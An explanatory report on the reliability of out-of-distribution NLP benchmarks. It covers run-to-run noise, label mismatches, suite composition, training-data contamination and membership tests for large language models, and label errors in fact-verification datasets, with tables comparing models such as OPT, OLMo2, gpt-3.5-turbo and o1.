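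Pooling training runs can also hide a pattern. Teney and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy on the tissue slides often fell during training while in-distribution accuracy rose. When they combined models from different starting points and kept only the last stage of training, the trend was no longer visible.

Each checkpoint in a run starts from the weights of the one before, so fifty checkpoints may carry no more information than ten independent measurements. With ten measurements, unrelated scores correlate beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. Seven models, two training datasets and 21 pairs of outside sets give 294 correlations, so around 15 could be that strong by chance.

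The examples within a test set can depend on each other too. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several NLI models ten times each and traced most of the instability on sets such as HANS to groups of similar examples whose predictions change together. Suppose a model answers each of 100 examples correctly half the time. The standard deviation of its accuracy from run to run is 5 points if the answers are independent, but 50 points if they all change together.

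Another problem is that some scores were near chance. After training on 128 MNLI examples, all four OPT models scored between 49.9% and 50.9% on WNLI and between 46.3% and 48.6% on PAWS. Small changes in these scores may reflect a shifting preference for "yes" or "no" rather than a change in understanding, and correlating them with another test set can give almost any result. The comparison across model sizes is also weaker because OLMo2-13B learned MNLI less well than the 7B version, scoring 61.2% against 75.1%.

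But noise can't explain the large differences in the table. OPT-30B scored 36 points higher on MNLI than on PAWS, and the spread over runs was about 4 points on each. So the evidence that a model can succeed on one outside set and fail on another is much stronger than the evidence about partial correlations.

### Two labels and borrowed tasks

Boglioni and colleagues removed neutral pairs to avoid differences in annotation between datasets, but this may have created a new difference. "The doctor visited the lawyer" neither entails nor contradicts "The lawyer visited the doctor", so the pair would be neutral in MNLI, but the correct answer in HANS is "no". A model trained with only contradictions as "no" examples hasn't learned to answer "no" to neutral pairs, which could explain some of its errors on HANS.

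Whether MNLI's neutral pairs are removed or merged with contradictions probably makes little difference. Mosbach and colleagues tried both with OPT and got very similar results on part of HANS, but they didn't run this check on the other sets in the table.

PAWS and WNLI come from different tasks. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. "The bus runs from Leeds to York" and "The bus runs from York to Leeds", for example, are not. One sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it, so converting "not a paraphrase" directly to "not entailed" would mark some correct answers wrong, though probably not many, because PAWS pairs usually contain nearly the same words.

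Mismatched labels can't be the main reason OPT failed on PAWS, because OLMo2-32B reached 69.6% with the same labels and amount of training data. Training on a matching task doesn't guarantee success either. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports that no model fine-tuned on QQP's duplicate questions exceeded 50.9% on a version of PAWS made from QQP.

WNLI recasts questions about pronouns as inference, in the way described earlier. A model may fail it because it can't work out who "she" refers to, rather than because it is poor at inference. Without PAWS and WNLI, OPT-30B's OOD scores still range from 53.0% to 86.0%, so the unevenness doesn't depend on those two borrowed tasks.

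Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found similar disagreement among 18 tests from four datasets, most of them designed to measure whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways. They ranked six types of model on each test and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average between tests was 0.22, compared with 0.76 when they repeated the same test with new training runs, so variation between training runs accounts for only part of the disagreement. Rankings agreed more closely between tests made from the same source data than between tests that shared a definition of the skill.

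### Choosing the members of a suite

Because the results are so uneven, the choice of test sets can determine which model scores highest. The table below shows the SNLI-trained models' average scores over different selections from the same seven outside sets.

| Test sets averaged | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Without WNLI and PAWS | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| MNLI, SciTail and RTE only | 77.8 | 71.9 |

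OLMo2's 6-point lead almost disappears without the two borrowed tasks and becomes a 6-point deficit on the last selection. Each selection is defensible, so a suite's makers should explain why they included each dataset. They should also mark scores near chance, which may mean a model has learned nothing useful for that test.

A new test set adds little to a suite if it behaves like one already included. If three sets expose the same shortcut, the average counts that weakness three times. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together during training, with correlations above 0.95, but that their correlations with scores on most of the specialised NLI sets were much lower.

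Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how well individual out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets reveal whether models rely on shortcuts. They ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure this, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and compared accuracy on the two groups. They then checked which OOD datasets produced a similar ranking.

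TriviaQA came closest, with a Kendall's τ above 0.8. The average over all five OOD datasets reached 0.76, and SQuAD's ordinary ID test reached 0.70. SearchQA reached only 0.25 and Natural Questions 0.09. One well-chosen OOD dataset was therefore at least as good at detecting these shortcuts as the average of five, but a poorly chosen one was worse than the ordinary ID test. The ranking of datasets could change for other weaknesses, because the study covers only shortcuts that were already known.

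A good test set isn't always good training data. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD.

Some popular pairings of training and test data have also become too easy to distinguish between good models. *Whispers of Doubt* collected 101 such combinations from recent publications and fine-tuned 19 models on them. On 14 of the OOD combinations, at least one model had an ID accuracy above 90% and lost no more than three points on the OOD data. One of these combinations, training on MNLI and testing on SNLI, is used in GLUE-X. Models trained on MNLI still struggled with DNLI, an inference dataset that GLUE-X leaves out.

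Difficulty can also vary within a single test set. Among accurate NLI models in that study, the best score was 98.9% on the part of HANS where two sentences share words in a different order, but only about 70% on each of the other two parts. On ANLI's three successive rounds, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. These models were trained on full datasets, so the word-order part of HANS, which many earlier models failed, is no longer much of a test for a well-trained model, though it could still be hard for a model trained on only 128 examples.

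A team that labels a sample of its own text may not need many examples. When fine-tuning OPT-13B, Mosbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 across checkpoints between accuracy on 50 randomly chosen out-of-distribution examples and accuracy on the full set. The 50 examples were enough to pick out the checkpoints that generalised well. This worked because the checkpoints differed widely. For a single model that gets about half the answers right, the margin of error with 50 examples is 14 percentage points.

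## Large language models: what is still unseen text?

A test set can be out-of-distribution only in relation to some training data. For the fine-tuned models in GLUE-X and BOSS, the training data was one labelled dataset with a known source and known rules. Large language models have no such reference point, because they are trained on much of the public web and often trained further on collections of labelled tasks. A user then describes a task in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples. A film review in a test set might differ from those examples but resemble millions of texts from pretraining, or even be one of them.

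Outsiders can't check whether a model has seen a text if its training data is private, so some researchers assume it hasn't. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that resist adversarial attacks also cope well with new text. It uses 300 product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart and 100 medical cases, and assumes that both sets were out of distribution for the Llama 2 and Mixtral models it tests. The relationship between the two kinds of robustness was negative for one model, positive for another and neutral for a third. But the training data of a model trained on the web probably includes a great many product reviews, so these results may be weak evidence of how the models handle new text.

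### gpt-3.5-turbo on BOSS

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues compared their small fine-tuned models with several language models, all now several generations old. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with examples from the ID dataset in its prompt. Each OOD score is the average over three datasets. (The fine-tuned toxicity scores differ slightly from those given earlier because the preprint lists two sets of figures.)

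| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | gpt-3.5-turbo, ID | gpt-3.5-turbo, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| Average | 88.4 | 53.5 | 67.8 | 58.2 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that small fine-tuned models are better for ID text and prompted language models are better for OOD text. The OOD conclusion is less well supported than the averages suggest, because gpt-3.5-turbo won on only seven of the 15 OOD datasets. Without its three largest wins (AdvCivil, DynaSent and SearchQA), it would have been 1.3 points behind on average.

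On toxicity and entity recognition, gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher on the "OOD" datasets than on the "ID" dataset. For a prompted model, these are different tests, and the gap in scores mostly reflects how hard they are and how people labelled them. On toxicity, label frequencies could explain nearly all of the difference between Civil Comments (probably about 90% benign) and AdvCivil (about 80% toxic). A detector that caught 86% of toxic comments and cleared 57% of benign ones would score about 60% on Civil Comments and 80% on AdvCivil, close to gpt-3.5-turbo's 60.2 and 80.6. Such a detector would be poor because it would flag more than two-fifths of benign comments.

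Prompted models also have to produce their answers in the right format. LLaMA-7B scored below 1 on all four entity datasets, which is probably too low to reflect only its ability to recognise names.

### Why gpt-3.5-turbo did better on DynaSent

The contrast is sharpest in sentiment analysis, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher than the fine-tuned model on DynaSent (77.18 vs. 47.38) but lower on Amazon reviews (87.75 vs. 90.94).

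gpt-3.5-turbo may have generalised better because it understood more of the language. It scored 74.46 on DynaSent without any examples. Examples from DynaSent's own training data raised the score to 79.10, only 1.9 points higher than with Amazon examples, so the model needed little help with the task.

Pretraining exposure may also have inflated the scores. DynaSent was public, so gpt-3.5-turbo may have seen its sentences and labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the scores and led memorisation to be mistaken for generalisation. However, gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 68.1 on MultiNLI, one of the most widely used datasets in the field, so if it had seen MultiNLI in pretraining, it hadn't memorised many of the labels.

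The third explanation is that the fine-tuned model had learned a convention that gpt-3.5-turbo had not. In the fine-tuned model's training data, "neutral" meant a three-star review, not a sentence that expresses no opinion. If a third of a test set were sentences that express no opinion and the fine-tuned model got them all wrong, it would lose 33 points, slightly more than the difference between the two models on DynaSent. The same convention would help it on Amazon reviews, where it outperformed gpt-3.5-turbo.

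LLaMA-7B's results suggest that language ability is only part of the explanation. Without examples, it scored 15 points below the fine-tuned model on Amazon reviews and 29 points below it on SST's film sentences, but 7 points above it on DynaSent. Something about DynaSent must be particularly hard for the fine-tuned model. It could be the neutral label or how the data was chosen. DynaSent's makers looked for sentences that a classifier got wrong, and Yuan and colleagues then kept the dataset partly because their fine-tuned model did badly on it. Neither step used gpt-3.5-turbo. It also beat the fine-tuned model by 13 points on ANLI, another dataset meant to fool models, but lost by 14 on WANLI, whose pairs imitate the fine-tuned model's training data.

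Scoring both models on only the positive and negative sentences would separate the effect of the neutral label from other effects. Other tests are needed to determine whether the models saw the text during training.

### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to look for the test items in the pretraining text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and checked 24 benchmarks against it. They cut each item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculated the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

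η = (pieces found in the corpus) / (all pieces)

An item is "dirty" if η, the share of its pieces that occur in the corpus, is at least 80%, and "clean" if η is below 20%. For example, if 102 of a passage's 120 pieces occur in the corpus, η is 85% and the passage is dirty.

For SQuAD, 40.1% of the sampled items were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web pages, compared with 2.8% in an older collection called the Pile. The share was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another, so one crawl is a poor guide to another. Clean benchmarks can also become dirty over time. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline or the Pile but a few in the 2025 crawls.

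The SQuAD figure is less serious than it sounds, because Xu and colleagues searched only for the passages in reading-comprehension datasets, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many other websites copy. A model that has read a passage may find questions about it easier, but it hasn't necessarily seen those questions or their answers. The search can also miss items because it requires exact matches, including capitalisation.

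Boglioni and colleagues found OLMo2's training data harder to search than they had expected, even though the data is open. Xu and colleagues' index now makes part of that search practical. It covers DCLM-baseline, a source of OLMo2's pretraining text, and returns counts within seconds.

For models whose training data is private, only the developer can run such a search, and the developer's report can still leave it unclear whether a model has seen a test set. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a scan of the training data for 208 benchmarks that found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any source. This percentage doesn't show how many test items were found. In a corpus of a billion documents, even 0.001% would be 10,000 documents, enough to contain every item in a test set of 1,000. The team removed the matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which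 it reports results, so an older dataset that someone else puts into a suite may still be in the training data.

*BenchMarker* (2026) searches the live web instead, assuming that a multiple-choice question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. This catches reworded questions better than exact matching does, but it can't show whether a particular model was trained on a given question.

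### Copies in other words

These searches miss reworded copies, which is a serious gap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo2. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They used embeddings to find the closest matches in a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data, then had a language model judge whether the matches were duplicates.

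Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. The best of the standard methods for removing test items removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether such copies matter. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, into halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the half they had left out of training. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, only slightly above chance, so the puzzles are weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR.

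In a more realistic test, they mixed the copies into ordinary training data, with four per copied item for every 10,000 examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Three models trained this way were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the untouched half than the same models trained without copies. For Olmo 3, over half of this difference arose because the model without copies got worse during training.

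The effect resembles fine-tuning on the benchmark itself. A model can become familiar with a dataset's style and conventions without seeing any of its test items. Pretraining could therefore bring a suite's test set in-distribution even if a search of the training data finds none of its items. Spiesberger and colleagues studied only code and reasoning benchmarks, though, and the effect varied greatly in size. Training on reworded copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on a different programming benchmark by 12 points, so the skill learned wasn't limited to one dataset.

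### Membership tests

Membership tests use a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a given text. Most rely on the tendency of models to predict text better if it was in their training data. Boglioni and colleagues tried two of these tests, Min-K%++ and *Time Travel in LLMs*, on OPT and OLMo2. The results were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models hadn't memorised the test sets outright.

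Later work shows that these tests would probably have given Boglioni and colleagues inconclusive results whether or not OLMo 2 had been trained on their datasets. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, whose training data can be checked. It compared texts from the training data with similar texts outside it, matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best tests reached an AUC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. Min-K%++ reached 0.56, and the method from *Time Travel in LLMs* reached 0.49.

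The matching matters because earlier evaluations often took the training texts from before 2017 and the other texts from 2023 or later, so a test could do well by detecting a text's age. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Purpose-built mathematics datasets were much easier to detect. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the more effective tests averaged 0.88. NLI and sentiment datasets also consist of short examples in a fixed format, so they may be easier to detect than ordinary web text, but Shi and colleagues didn't include any. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that stronger tests can easily beat chance, but they require training additional models for comparison, which most people checking a large model can't afford.

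The list of training sources may be more informative here than either test Boglioni and colleagues ran. Shi and colleagues list FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions, among the data used in the middle stage of OLMo 2's training. The original version of FLAN included SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, RTE, WNLI and PAWS. If OLMo 2's data included their training portions, the model had already been trained on these tasks before Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned it. This might partly explain why the largest OLMo 2 model scored 17 to 22 points higher than the largest OPT model on WNLI and PAWS.

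### Comparing scores on different items

Exposure distorts a suite only if it changes the scores, so another approach is to compare a model's scores on items it may have seen with its scores on items it probably hasn't. *HRM-Text* (2026) does this for two small models by grouping benchmark questions according to how much of their text also occurs in the pretraining data. The only significant difference was in the larger model's scores on DROP, one of MRQA's held-out datasets, and it appeared when a match was defined as 13 consecutive tokens but not 20. With two models, two match lengths and several benchmarks, one significant difference could be due to chance. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a clearer effect in OLMo-2-1B, which scored 4.3 points higher on items with exact matches in its training data.

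Matched items may also be easier for other reasons. For example, a question about a famous battle is more likely to be on the web than one about an obscure battle, and a model is also more likely to know its answer even if it has never seen the question.

Newly written items avoid this problem if people write them by the original procedure, as Miller and colleagues did with their new Wikipedia questions for SQuAD. The new items might still be harder, however. Suppose a model scores 90 on the old items and 84 on the new ones, while an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 80 and 77. Harder items then probably explain about three points of the first model's six-point drop, and exposure could explain the other three.

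Comparing scores on old and new items can still miss the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found. If training on reworded copies improves performance on every item of the same style, both scores rise together and the difference stays small. New items therefore show whether a model has memorised particular answers, but not whether it was trained on similar items.

Another option is to add new labels to old text, as in the 2026 argument-mining competition, because a model can't have memorised labels that didn't exist when it was trained.

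For question answering, researchers can also remove the passage, as Serra Ortega and colleagues did with MRQA's datasets. Any correct answers must then come from general knowledge, guessing or memory of the dataset, though the test can't show which.

### Errors inherited from the source datasets

A suite also contains the labelling errors in its component datasets. Like mismatched label schemes, these errors prevent a model that makes no mistakes from getting a perfect score, so they matter more as models improve. A model that scores higher than a mistake-free model would must be reproducing some of the errors.

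LLM-AggreFact is a recent collection that combines 11 datasets for fact verification, the task of deciding whether a document supports a statement. Developers use such datasets to test programs that check language models' output for invented facts. *Verify with Caution* (2025) used the collection to study these programs and found that their errors in estimating accuracy varied from one system to another. The paper lists its assumption that the human labels were accurate as a possible flaw in its analysis.

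In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels. They drew examples from the 11 datasets and three others, removed unverifiable statements, and balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 examples. Four language models judged each example. Two people reviewed the examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks.

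This left 344 cases to review. The original label was wrong in 117, another 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were clear mistakes by the language models. In one ambiguous case, the document mentions the "Red Devils" and the statement mentions "United". A reader who knows that both are names for Manchester United would call the statement supported, but another reader might not.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models they tested, with ranks among nine models in brackets. None of these models is current.

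| Model | Original labels | After correction | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every model's score rose, by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for this task, changed rank the most, falling from second to fifth. Someone choosing a fact checker from the original scores would have preferred MiniCheck to o1, but after correction MiniCheck was 4 points behind.

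The method of finding errors probably exaggerates this reversal. People reviewed an example only if at least one of four general-purpose language models disagreed with its label, so corrections tend to favour models that give similar answers to those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The selection strongly affected scores on the ambiguous examples, since at least one of the four models had disagreed with the official label on each. o1 scored a macro F1 of 9.4 on these examples, while random guessing between two labels would give about 50 on a balanced set. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the data. Reviewing a random sample would avoid this bias.

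The errors were also spread unevenly across the datasets. In the part taken from AggreFact-CNN, a set of summaries of CNN articles, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it rose from 45 to 47. An average over the merged collection hides this difference, and a suite's makers could reasonably give AggreFact-CNN less weight or relabel it. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced the examples first.

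### Which datasets still separate models

Correcting the labels makes it easier to see where models really differ. Seo and colleagues raised o1's overall score to 88.7 by putting nine worked examples in its prompt, and compared the model with MiniCheck on each part of the collection.

| Source of examples | o1 with examples | MiniCheck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 93.2 | 89.8 | 3.4 |
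| LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets | 85.4 | 82.0 | 3.4 |
| Hover | 85.3 | 74.9 | 10.4 |
| CoverBench | 75.1 | 59.3 | 15.8 |

Hover and CoverBench separate the two models best. Hover requires combining facts from several documents, and CoverBench includes tables and other structured data. The gap between the models on these parts is more likely to reflect ability than the gap on the original labels. When Seo and colleagues added synthetic multi-step reasoning examples to another small model's training data, its score rose by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, but by 1 point or less on the other two parts.

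Results from 2026 are similarly uneven in the older suites. GPT-5.2 did far better on AEC's online debates than on FINARG's earnings calls, and the scores of a larger version of Qwen3 and the 1.7B version still differ by 4 points on MRQA's held-out datasets. Neither these results nor gpt-3.5-turbo's scores from 2023 show how the strongest models of late 2026 would rank on a whole suite.

A dataset used for OOD testing can also become training data for later models. ANLI is one of the OOD test sets in BOSS, and gpt-3.5-turbo got only 49.5% of it right. MiniCheck's developers later trained it on 14,000 ANLI examples, and Seo and colleagues used 57,000 to train their model. ANLI's test portion is therefore in-distribution for those two models.
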